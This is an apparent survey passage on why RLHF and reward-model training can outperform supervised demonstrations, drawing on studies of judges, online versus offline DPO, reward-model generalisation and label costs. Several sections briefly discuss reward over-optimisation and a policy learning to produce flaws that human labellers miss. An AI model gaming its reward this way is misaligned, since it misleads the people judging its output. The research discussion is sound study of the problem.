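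The choice of judges also matters. Expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the pairs, but readers without training preferred it in only 44.0%. The untrained readers agreed with one another little more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.07 to 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.41 to 0.67 among the experts. In their written reasons, the untrained readers tended to praise text that flowed well and was easy to follow. After learning which passages a model had written, one expert worried about having rewarded readability over originality too. Feedback from the untrained readers would have pushed a policy towards prose that experienced writers rejected.

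People can also sometimes improve on the best answer a model offers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an extra step in which Meta's annotators chose the better of two answers and could then edit it. Meta ranked the edited answer first, the original winner second and the loser third. Meta assumed this order instead of getting it from independent judges, but the step makes sense only if annotators can often improve on the model's better answer, at least with a draft in front of them. Editing is a middle case that the contrast between writing from scratch and choosing from a pair leaves out.

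### When judging is the harder task

People miss a lot when they check an answer, and in one task writing a misleading answer was easier than catching one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked labellers to list everything wrong with short summaries, each covering a single aspect of a longer text. Other labellers had written some of the summaries to contain a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Labellers working alone found the planted flaw 27 ± 5% of the time. Labellers who were shown eight criticisms from a language model found it 45 ± 5% of the time.

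Unaided labellers also overrated ordinary model answers. They found something wrong with 54% of the model's summaries and rated the summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average. Labellers who saw the model's criticisms found fault with 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. Some of the extra faults they found were trivial, but they also found more major and critical errors. A policy trained on the unaided ratings would have been rewarded for summaries whose faults the raters had overlooked.

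Saunders and colleagues also measured the models' own generation–verification gap, the amount by which checking an answer is easier than producing one. They had a model write two answers and keep the one it privately estimated was less likely to contain a flaw, then compared that choice with a single answer. If a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, the choice should be better, and it was on every task except those the models couldn't do at all. They repeated the test by having the model criticise each answer in writing and keeping the answer that came off better. A person judged how serious the criticisms of summaries were, and a program decided whether criticisms were valid on the other tasks, which had checkable answers. The private estimate worked better on summaries and logic puzzles, which suggests that the models could detect flaws they did not put into words. Written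 criticism worked better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. Larger models didn't clearly close the difference between the two methods.

That result is about models, so it is only indirect evidence on whether people judge better than they write. Saunders and colleagues note as a limitation that evaluation is not always easier than generation. For instance, judging a plan to solve climate change may require answering economic questions as hard as the original question. Their own task was easy and took people up to about ten minutes.

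### Whether the gap is needed at all

A judge can miss most flaws and still choose the better of two answers more often than not. A simple model shows how far that goes. Suppose that a policy's answers to one prompt vary in true quality along a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the policy's average. A judge gives each answer a score that has a correlation ρ with its quality. An answer that the judge scores one standard deviation above average is then, on average, ρ standard deviations better than average. Now draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score. That score will average m(n), the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal curve, so the expected gain in quality is

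gain = ρ · m(n)

where m(4) is about 1.03, m(16) about 1.77 and m(64) about 2.34. The correlation also determines how often the judge puts a random pair in the right order, which is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. A judge with ρ = 0.5 gets 67% of pairs right.

| Pairs ordered correctly | ρ | Gain, best of 4 | Gain, best of 16 | Gain, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
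| 67% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.66 |

If the people who could write demonstrations are on average L standard deviations better than the policy, a perfect imitator of their answers would gain L. Selecting among n samples beats imitation when ρ · m(n) is greater than L. With L = 0.4, four samples are enough for a judge who picks the better answer in two of every three pairs. A judge who does so in three of every five pairs needs more than four samples but fewer than sixteen.

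The formula does not include the judge's own writing ability. Someone with mediocre judgement who writes worse than the policy's average answer can still push the policy past writers who are slightly better than that average. Much of the gain comes from the judge picking from n answers while the writer produces only one. A writer who wrote four drafts and used the same mediocre judgement to pick the best would also improve. A policy can therefore overtake its demonstrators even if no one is especially good at recognising good answers, so its doing so is not evidence that anyone is.

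The size of L matters a lot, though. If the writers lead by two standard deviations, the judge with ρ = 0.5 would need nearly 20,000 samples per prompt to match them. This fits the usual practice of doing SFT first, since demonstrations bring an untrained model close to the writers. Once L is near zero, almost any judge who does better than chance can raise the policy above them.

Agreement rates give a rough estimate of ρ in practice. If two judges are equally good and make independent errors, the correlation between their scores is ρ². Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed 65% of the time when comparing samples from one policy, which is the relevant case because best-of-n also chooses among samples from a single policy. Under those assumptions, 65% agreement implies a ρ of about 0.67, and so a gain of about 0.7 from the best of four. This ρ is probably too high, because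 judges who share a bias agree more often than their accuracy warrants. Averaging over people reduces the errors they don't share. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

The model assumes that ρ stays the same however many answers the judge sees. In practice a reward model chooses the answers, and the summarisation policies that optimised hardest against their reward model ended up with scores that were negatively correlated with human preference. Choosing among sixty-four samples may therefore improve answers much less than the table shows. If a policy learns to produce the kind of flaw that three in four labellers missed in Saunders and colleagues' experiment, ρ could approach zero or even become negative, and with a negative ρ, more selection makes the answers worse.

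### Removing bad answers instead of surpassing good ones

The Llama 2 report combines the first explanation with a second, that the reward model quickly learns to give low scores to the poor answers that the policy picked up from careless annotators. The report supports this with a plot of reward-model scores, in which the lowest-scoring answers disappear over successive versions of the model. Training was designed to raise those scores, so the plot can't establish that the answers improved by any other standard. But the explanation is plausible and would account for a good deal of reinforcement learning's advantage.

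A policy can beat its demonstrators in head-to-head comparisons without ever writing anything better than a good demonstration. Suppose nine in ten demonstrations score 7 out of 10 and the tenth, written in a hurry, scores 2. A perfect imitator averages 6.5. If training on comparisons only removes the bad answers, the policy always scores 7. Against a random demonstration it ties nine times in ten and wins the tenth, for a win rate of 55% with ties split evenly. That is close to WebGPT's 56% against its demonstrators. To reach the 61% that the small summarisation model scored against Reddit authors, about 22% of the demonstrations would have to be bad, which seems plausible for Reddit.

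The ratings of the larger summarisation model fit this less well. Of the summaries written by Reddit authors, 23% got the top score, compared with 45% of the policy's. The policy would have had to discard about half of the Reddit summaries to produce that increase only by removing poor ones. That is more than a careless minority, which suggests that the policy also improved on ordinary work, though its longer summaries explain part of the difference.

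If comparisons mostly remove bad answers, a developer can get the same result by filtering the demonstrations or hiring more careful writers, and SFT will catch up. If the policy writes answers that no demonstrator could, filtering will not be enough. Either way, people must tell good answers from bad, but this is much easier when they only have to remove the bad ones. Most people can tell a careless answer from a competent one, but telling a very good answer from a slightly better one is closer to the hard case in which even the researchers agreed only 65% of the time.

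### An experiment that would measure the cause

A direct test would have the same people write and judge, then train one policy on their written answers and another on their judgments. Each person would write answers to some prompts and, for other prompts of the same kind, choose the best of several samples from one starting model. Independent graders or checkable answers would supply the scores. From these scores we could calculate L and ρ for each person and predict who should help more as a judge than as a writer.

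Training would then use one supervised loss throughout and an equal number of prompts, with four sets of answers:

- the answers that people wrote;
- the model samples that people chose;
- model samples picked at random;
- the best of several human answers to each prompt, as chosen by the same people.

Comparing the chosen samples with random ones measures what the judges contributed, because the model wrote both. Comparing the chosen samples with the human-written answers measures the effect that the usual explanation predicts, plus any benefit of training on the model's own text. Having the model rephrase the human answers before training would remove some of that benefit from the comparison. The set of best human answers tests the rival reading: if a policy trained on it does as well as one trained on the chosen samples, then people's judgement mattered but the model's ability to go beyond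 human writing did not.

Another check would be to repeat the experiment with better writers and the same judges. The advantage of judging should shrink as the writers' lead L grows, and disappear once L exceeds ρ · m(n). Sharma and colleagues ran something close to this with language models in both roles, and found that a strong model's demonstrations were worth at least as much as its judgements. Chakrabarty and Dhillon used people in both roles but did not train a model on their choices.

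## Reward models may generalise better than policies

A policy trained online, on fresh samples scored by a reward model, usually does better than one trained only on the human comparisons. The skill of the human judges cannot explain this gain. Models may learn to score answers more easily than they learn to write them. If so, a reward model would learn more from a set of comparisons than a policy trained on them directly, and online training would pass that advantage on to the policy. Swamy and colleagues make the most detailed case for this idea, starting with why online training should make no difference.

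### Why the online step should add nothing

Scoring more answers with a reward model adds no human judgements beyond the comparisons the model was trained on. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a rule in information theory that processing data cannot increase the information they contain about their source.

The proof by Swamy and colleagues that the offline and online routes lead to the same policy assumes that training finds the exact best solution, and that policies and reward models can express the same scoring rules, so that for every reward model there is a policy whose log-probabilities match its scores. The simplest version of the proof leaves out the starting model. In place of the KL penalty, the online objective rewards entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The proof then takes three steps:

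1. Offline training treats log π(y | x) as the score of answer y in the Bradley–Terry formula, and finds the policy π̂ under which the labellers' choices are most probable.
2. Reward-model training minimises the same loss over the same scoring rules, so it finds the same one: r̂(x, y) = log π̂(y | x).
3. Online training maximises E[r̂(x, y)] plus the entropy of π. Substituting for r̂ turns this sum into −KL(π ‖ π̂), which is highest when π = π̂.

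Online training therefore reaches the same result as offline training, regardless of how many comparisons there are or how few of the possible answers they cover. This also holds with a starting model and a KL penalty, provided the policy class contains the best of all possible policies.

Real models may not meet these conditions. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when a model cannot express its target, still assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

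| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best policy | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy cannot | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win; they tie if both can express the same scoring rules |

A limited policy does better under RLHF than under DPO because the reward model first learns the true reward exactly, and training then finds the best policy possible within those limits. DPO fits the limited policy directly to the comparisons, which may not produce that best policy. Shi and colleagues confirmed this pattern on a small scale with GPT-2. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers and used a perfect reward model, and DPO did better when they restricted the reward model instead.

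Engineers normally build the reward model from the same network as the policy, so we would expect the two to generalise about equally well. Shi and colleagues show that an online form of DPO can still beat both RLHF and standard DPO when neither model can express its target, but in their analysis the policy gets true human preferences on its new samples. This amounts to collecting more human data, so the result cannot explain why online training helps when no new human data is collected.

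### The gap appears anyway

Swamy and colleagues designed an experiment to match the conditions of their proof as closely as they could. They used the Reddit summarisation data and three open Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model with one pass of SFT on about 117,000 demonstrations. They then trained the offline policies with DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. They trained the reward models on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT models with one extra layer to output a score.

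For online training, the researchers sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model and paired the best with the worst. They then trained on these pairs with DPO, using the same settings as before. Earlier comparisons had often set DPO against PPO, which mixes the effect of the data with that of the algorithm. The researchers also tuned offline DPO until it scored well above published results, to avoid comparing online training with a weak baseline. They drew all the samples at the start of each run instead of refreshing them as the policy changed, so "online" here means a single round of new data.

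Online DPO still beat offline DPO. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, and improved it more than a second offline pass over the comparisons did, even though the reward model had learned from the same comparisons as that policy. When the researchers trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons, online training from the SFT model kept a win-rate lead of about 10 to 12 points.

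The gap also appears outside summarisation. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that online training strongly outperformed offline methods on both mathematics and instruction following. Refreshing the policy's samples only occasionally worked about as well as doing so continuously. The mathematics result is less puzzling than the others because a program can check each new answer, which adds new information.

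### Explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations for the gap and tried to falsify each one. One explanation is that a policy learns more from feedback on answers it is likely to give than on answers it would never write. They countered this with a theoretical argument rather than an experiment. In principle, an engineer could use the reward model to compute the best policy by working backwards through every possible answer, without sampling any. In practice, there are far too many possible answers to do this. A policy trained for a limited number of steps might still learn faster from its own answers.

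Another possible explanation is that offline training fails to keep the policy near its starting model. DPO compares the policy with the starting model only on the answers in its dataset, so nothing directly stops the policy from drifting on other answers. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but they cite experiments in which adding an explicit reverse KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap, and others in which methods without an explicit penalty did well. In their own experiment, the offline and online runs had the same form of penalty.

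Online training might also be an easier optimisation problem. Extra data can reduce the computation needed to find a solution even when they add no information, just as filling in more of a Sudoku grid makes the puzzle easier although the printed numbers already determine the answer. To test this, the researchers also sampled answers to the prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the online training data. The win rate barely changed. This is evidence against a benefit that keeps growing with more samples, but the original samples may already have provided the full benefit.

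The best public reward models train on a wider mix of comparisons than most policies do, so perhaps reward models can make better use of varied data. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, a reward model learning which routes through a maze are good needs comparisons that prefer some successful routes to other routes, which can come from anywhere. A policy needs comparisons at every junction to learn the best direction at each one.

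To test whether this mattered for summaries, the researchers replaced the human comparisons with a narrow set in which GPT-4o chose between pairs of samples from the SFT policy. A round of online training after offline DPO still improved the policy, so varied data cannot be the whole explanation. But when both methods started from the SFT model, online training did only about as well as offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since online training then amounts to relabelling the SFT model's samples with a less direct judge. The result suggests that much of the original gap arose because the offline policies had learned from other models' answers.

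The remaining explanation is that reward models generalise better than policies to answers unlike those they trained on. According to Swamy and colleagues, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reported evidence of this. Because DPO treats β log(π/π₀) as an answer's score, a DPO-trained policy can also serve as a reward model, called its implicit reward model. The study found that this implicit model generalised less well than an ordinary reward model to unfamiliar answers.

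That comparison changed two things at once, because DPO scores answers through token probabilities and also uses the starting model. Swamy and colleagues separated the two with a third type of model, which scored answers by the sum of their tokens' log-probabilities and ignored the starting model. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out human choices best, followed by the version without the starting model and then the DPO version. The order was the same when they used each model to pick the best of many samples. Ordinary reward models therefore judge unfamiliar answers better, but they are already better on familiar ones, which unfamiliarity cannot explain.

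### A simple scorer may narrow the search

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary takes a simpler function than writing one. They relate this to computer science, where checking a solution is often much easier than finding it. If a model needs fewer examples to learn simpler functions, it would learn to judge summaries well from a set of comparisons too small to teach it to write them well.

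The difficulty lies in what a policy has to represent. Suppose that r is the reward of a complete answer. The best policy chooses each token according to a quantity Q:

Q(next token) = log Σ exp(r(y)), summed over all complete answers y that begin with the text so far followed by that token

A reward model only has to learn r for finished answers, whereas a policy trained on comparisons has to learn Q at every position. Q depends on everything that could come afterwards. In the version Shi and colleagues derive, which includes the starting model, Q also depends on how that model would be likely to continue. A rule such as "the last sentence should answer the question" is simple to state as a reward, but to choose the first word well, a policy has to estimate which openings tend to lead to such an ending. Although r and Q determine each other in theory, computing Q from r requires reinforcement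 learning or something equally laborious.

This explanation does not require the reward model to be smaller than the policy. Neural networks trained in the usual way tend to find simple functions first, so even a large reward model can learn a simple rule. Online training then looks for a policy that is best under that rule, which leaves far fewer candidates than offline training, where any policy is possible. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under conditions similar to those of their first proof, offline training would find the same policy if it could be restricted to this smaller set. They know of no practical way to impose the restriction other than training a reward model and optimising against it.

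Shi and colleagues prove that learning the reward takes fewer comparisons in one example. Suppose the true reward depends on only k of the d features that a model can detect. With n comparisons, a reward model's error can fall to about k·log(d)/n, whereas a DPO policy's error stays at about d/n, because Q mixes the few relevant features with everything in the starting model. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model has roughly a third of the error, ignoring constants. The proof covers only answers of two tokens. It also gets the lower error from a method that searches for the best set of k features, which nobody uses to train reward models. Their more practical method has a weaker guarantee, with error that shrinks only as 1/√n. In an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models pulled ahead of DPO's implicit ones as the data became scarcer.

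### Testing the simple-scorer explanation

Swamy and colleagues first tested whether judging summaries is simple. They held the policy fixed, varied the size of the reward model, and used the reward model to choose the best of n samples. Reward models much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as those of equal size, and reward models larger than the policy did no better. This fits the idea that a small network is enough to judge a summary. But human labels are noisy, and if that noise limits a reward model's accuracy, extra parameters would not help even if the task were hard.

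They then looked for tasks on which the gap should vanish. When answers are very short, a policy has almost nothing to plan ahead for, and writing an answer becomes about as simple as judging one. They cut the summaries to two words and used GPT-4o to generate the pairs, choose between them and do the final grading. On 6,000 prompts, adding a round of online DPO after offline DPO raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point.

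The other test made judging harder by using ROUGE-L as the reward. A model can judge a summary accurately under ROUGE-L only if it can predict the reference summary, and a model that can do that can simply output the reference. Online training gained nothing on this test, even though there was room to improve, since an extra pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

The two results are the best evidence for the explanation, since the researchers predicted them beforehand and the gap had appeared in most of their other experiments. But both experiments changed more than the relative difficulty of judging and writing. A two-word summary also leaves little room for a policy's early mistakes to affect what comes later, or for differences in wording. The ROUGE-L result may only show that an inaccurate reward model doesn't help. The model saw the post but not the reference, so it had no way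 to score summaries of new posts accurately.

Two of the other experiments also raise problems for this explanation. If learning a reward model first makes the search easier, online training from the SFT model should have beaten offline DPO on the narrow set of GPT-4o-labelled samples, but it did not. Shi and colleagues take this result as support for their claim that online DPO cannot make up for a policy's lack of capacity. The constant gap of 10 to 12 points is also hard to interpret. It should disappear with enough comparisons, because a policy could then learn Q directly, and Swamy and colleagues infer that the available data fall far short of that amount. But the gap could also stay constant because its cause has nothing to do with simplicity.

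The evidence is also limited, since nearly all of it comes from one task, with GPT-4o as the main judge and models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The experiments don't show how much either kind of training improves on SFT, although the paper cites other work with similar results when reward learning replaces SFT on demonstrations.

### A policy can judge well without writing well

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that a different weakness explains why policies judge answers poorly. They prove that a policy used as a reward model can score good answers highly without learning to write them, contrary to the usual intuition that it must learn to write them and so has a harder task.

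A DPO-trained policy scores an answer by how much its probability has risen relative to the starting model, and a probability can rise by a large factor and still be tiny. If β = 1 and every correct answer scores 2 more than every incorrect one, the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 88% preference for the correct answer, but the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. If the starting model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still write a correct answer only about seven times in a billion.

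The team tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid. Used as an implicit reward model, it picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. But when asked to generate a route, it never produced a valid one.

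This is a problem for the plainest form of the simple-scorer explanation, since the policy here learned to judge as well as the reward model did. It doesn't refute the claim that a good policy is harder to learn than a good reward model, since the policy never became good. Online training with the same scores and the same β would not have helped, because the best policy, π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z, would be the same near-useless one. The policy could move far enough only with a larger gap in scores or a weaker KL penalty.

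Razin and colleagues instead argue that implicit reward models, which score an answer using the probabilities a language model gives its words, generalise worse because they are more sensitive to wording. Raising the probability of "Yes" as the first word of a preferred answer lowers the probability of the alternatives, including words that mean the same thing. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the complete answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training on one raises the scores of the others. In the simplest case the paper analyses, with one-token answers and a frozen network, the implicit model does no better than chance on words it was not trained on.

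In a small experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and four handwritten answers expressing agreement were always preferred to four expressing disagreement. Both types of reward model learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the ordinary reward models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit ones got only about 2% right, preferring disagreement in almost every case.

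The difference was smaller on UltraFeedback, a public collection of comparisons, in tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reward models were usually more accurate than implicit ones on new answers, and on answers that the researchers had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. On new subjects, such as mathematics and code for models trained on general chat, the implicit models did about as well or better. So reward models generalise better than policies to unfamiliar wording, but not necessarily to unfamiliar subjects.

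Online training mostly needs the first kind of generalisation, since the reward model has to score new wordings of answers to familiar kinds of prompt. Sensitivity to wording could therefore explain much of the online gap even if judging answers were no easier than writing them. However, the results on two-word summaries fit this explanation poorly. The one-token proof suggests that implicit reward models should do particularly badly when answers are very short, but Swamy and colleagues found almost no gap there. An experiment that varied answer length and novelty of wording separately would help to decide between the two explanations.

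### Earlier evidence from mathematics

The idea that a model trained to score answers can get more from the same data than a model trained to write them was influential before RLHF became common. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on school mathematics problems with written solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each by its final answer, and trained a second model, a verifier, to predict which were correct. On test problems, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

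Unlike the summarisation study, this experiment compares a scorer, the verifier, with SFT. The comparison favours the verifier, though, because it learned from marks on 100 attempts per problem that the fine-tuned model never received, and it could choose among 100 attempts in the test. With small training sets, the verifier overfitted and did not help, whereas Shi and colleagues found with GPT-2 that learning a reward helped most when comparisons were scarce. Cobbe and colleagues also found that pairing a large writer with a small verifier worked better than the reverse. They suggested that the verifier may rely on fairly coarse cues to a bad solution, which is roughly the kind of simplicity that Swamy and colleagues have in mind.

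In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used human supervision only for the easier levels of a set of competition mathematics problems, and tested on the harder levels. Reward models trained on the easy problems were still useful on the hard ones, both for choosing among samples and for reinforcement learning, and they let policies improve on the results of SFT on the easy problems. The easy and hard problems came from the same subjects and had the same style, so this was a favourable case for generalisation.

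### Where reward models break down

Reward models don't generalise well everywhere, so developers can't optimise against them indefinitely. Stiennon and colleagues found that their summarisation policies got worse as optimisation continued. Researchers call this problem over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising after the true quality of the answers has stopped improving.

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the problem without them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method lets a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and supply the labels. Smaller proxy reward models learn from those labels, and the policy then trains against a proxy while the gold model records the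 true score. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d · (a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), after which further optimisation does harm. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks.

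That last result seems to conflict with the finding that small reward models judge summaries as well as large ones, but the two studies covered different ranges of model size. Gao and colleagues used proxies with as few as 3 million parameters, whereas the smallest reward model in the summarisation experiments had 1.4 billion. Human labels are also noisier than labels from a single gold model, which would hide some of the benefit of size. Swamy and colleagues optimised only gently, by choosing the best of 25 samples. This moves the distribution of answers a KL divergence of only about 2.3 from the original, less than a sixth of the distance that the main policies of Stiennon and colleagues moved. The results of Swamy and colleagues therefore show that a reward model is a better guide than the offline policy close to the starting point, but not whether this holds further away.

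Ackermann and colleagues explain why the guide gets worse. A reward model that cannot express people's true preferences has to approximate them, and it does so most accurately on the kind of answers in its training data. As the policy changes, it writes different answers, for which another approximation would be better. Even unlimited comparisons of the old kind wouldn't fix this. Their remedy is to retrain the reward model several times on the same comparisons, giving each pair a weight:

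weight = [πᵢ(A) · πᵢ(B)] / [π₁(A) · π₁(B)]

Here πᵢ is the current policy and π₁ is the SFT model that wrote the pair. Pairs that the current policy is likely to write get more weight. They report that this method, without new labels, produces better policies on Reddit summaries and a chatbot task than either DPO or PPO with a fixed reward model. A reward model fitted once therefore leaves some useful information in the comparisons unused, and which information is useful depends on the current policy.

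*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model on the policy's own answers. The reward model learns to predict the average score of the policy's answers to each prompt. The method then treats answers that score well above this average as good examples and those well below it as bad ones, and ignores the rest, so the update needs no labels from people or other models. It raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, whereas more training on fixed comparisons raised it only to 76.4%.

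The effect on policies was larger. Ordinary reinforcement learning against the original reward model raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 50.0% to 51.7%, but lowered its score on Arena-Hard from 31.9% to 30.2%. With the improved reward model, the policy reached 54.2% and 33.9%. These gains are modest, and a language model judged the responses, but the results show that online training may improve a policy only a little when the reward model stays fixed.

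### Whether models judge better than they write

A trained reward model has learned from thousands of comparisons, so its success does not show that language models are naturally better at judging answers than at writing them. Researchers in 2024 often concluded that they are not. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) measured how often models answered questions correctly and how often they picked a correct answer from several of their own. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 37.1% when answering trivia questions and 20.2% when choosing among its answers. The 70-billion-parameter version, the largest, did slightly better on school mathematics when choosing, scoring 46.2% compared with 43.0% when answering.

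These figures come from cases the researchers singled out because the models often failed to give a valid choice. In the trivia test this happened 25.8% of the time. If the scoring counted those failures as wrong, a model that chose at random the rest of the time would have scored about 27.5%, so invalid responses explain much of the drop but not all of it. The low scores therefore reflect weak instruction-following as well as poor judgement. A reward model cannot give an invalid response of this kind because it only outputs a number.

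Newer models seem to do better. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models can represent the past, asked models to choose between the correct answer and a wrong answer they had written themselves. All the reasoning models were able to reject their own mistakes. The paper notes that this conflicts with the 2024 findings, and suggests that either historical imitation is unusually easy to criticise or reasoning has changed how well models judge relative to how well they write. The test was also relatively easy, since each pair contained one correct answer and one that the scoring had already marked down. The task is usually harder for a reward model in online training, which must rank 25 samples from one policy that may all be acceptable or all share the same flaw.

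## Comparisons are cheaper and more numerous than demonstrations

Feedback training could also win simply because it gets more data. Choosing between two answers usually takes less work than writing one, so the same budget buys more comparisons than demonstrations. A reward model trained on those comparisons can keep scoring new answers after the labellers have finished.

"More data" can mean more labels, more prompts or more scored answers. In the InstructGPT project, the reward model scored about 20 of the policy's answers for every demonstration contractors wrote. Labels limit how much a model can learn about what people want, while prompts and scored answers determine how much practice it gets. More practice doesn't always help. When Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the prompts for online training, the win rate barely changed.

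### How many labels developers collect

Ouyang et al. and the Llama 2 team published their own counts. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the data sizes for the smallest OLMo 2 model, a recent open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) gives them for its successor, Olmo 3 Instruct, which is also open. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes an Arabic–English model.

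| Model | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Ratio of comparisons to demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (2020) | 123,169 | 64,832 | 0.5 |
| WebGPT (2021) | about 6,000 | about 21,500 | 3.6 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 12,725 | 33,207 rankings of 4 to 9 answers | 2.6 rankings |
| Llama 2-Chat (2023) | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | 51 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 861,812 | 371,767 | 0.4 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | 0.1 |
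| Arabic–English model (2026) | about 2.94 million | about 195,000 | 0.07 |

Comparisons outnumbered demonstrations when developers paid people for both. The summarisation study is an exception because Reddit users had already written the demonstrations for free. The data-volume explanation has trouble accounting for this study, since the feedback model beat a much larger supervised one even though there were only about half as many comparisons as demonstrations.

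Demonstrations came to outnumber comparisons in the open recipes once models began to write the demonstrations. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about 2.25 million SFT examples, with answers from models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. There are fewer distinct prompts, because some were repeated up to 16 times with different answers. Even with this many demonstrations, DPO after SFT raised the 32-billion-parameter version's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 69.1% to 78.6%, though it lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 83.9 to 80.6.

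### What a label costs

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used GPT-4o to produce data for school mathematics, at $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison. For human labels, they cite Kiela and colleagues' estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and the $0.67 per comparison that Lee and colleagues paid. They conclude that a human demonstration costs between one and two times as much as a comparison, though at $0.50 the demonstration is cheaper. The two human prices come from separate projects, so they don't show what the same worker would charge for each job.

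The time saved by comparing two answers instead of writing one probably depends on the length of the answer. A judge reads the prompt and two answers, while a writer reads the prompt and composes one answer. Suppose that composing a token takes ten times as long as reading one. The Llama 2 report gives average lengths for several public sets of comparisons. In the summarisation set, posts average 336 tokens and summaries 35, so writing a summary would take about 1.7 times as long as comparing two. In the WebGPT set, questions average 48 tokens and answers 189, so writing an answer would take about 4.5 times as long as comparing two. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out checking facts, which could take a judge as long as a writer.

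Comparing even short texts takes time. Labellers for Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours on 64,832 comparisons, and each thousand hours adds nearly a minute to the average time per comparison.

Prices per label also leave out the cost of running the project. Lambert puts a small contract for human comparisons at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects teams to discard more of the early batches for poor quality. Comparisons also go out of date. Meta's annotators had to judge answers from each new version of Llama 2-Chat, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it has seen. Demonstrations don't have this problem, since teams can use them to train any new model from the start.

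### How much each label tells the model

A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. Errors reduce this. If the two answers are equally likely to be the better one and a judge picks correctly with probability p, the choice carries

1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

A single comparison by a judge who is right three times in four gives 0.19 bits. Finer questions give a little more information. Meta's annotators marked how strongly they preferred the winner on a four-level scale, which gives eight possible outcomes, or at most three bits. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits, because the order of many pairs follows from the order of others.

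A demonstration carries far more information than a comparison. The amount for a given model is the demonstration's total SFT loss in bits. If the model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.5, the answer carries 200 bits, about as much as a thousand comparisons from the judge with p = 0.75. The 64,832 summary comparisons contain at most eight kilobytes, while the Reddit demonstrations, at about 35 tokens each and one bit per token, contain more than 500 kilobytes.

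The volume explanation therefore fails if we count information instead of labels. But most of a demonstration's bits record details that nobody cares about, such as which of two synonyms the writer used, while all of a comparison's information is about which answer someone preferred. A few bits about preferences can have a large effect if the pretrained model can already write in many styles and training only has to select one. Ten error-free bits can pick out one style from 1,024.

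The one-bit limit also holds only if the policy wrote both answers. Offline preference training often uses answers from stronger models. Those comparisons are partly demonstrations, because each one shows the policy a complete answer that it might not have produced itself.

### Spending the same budget in different ways

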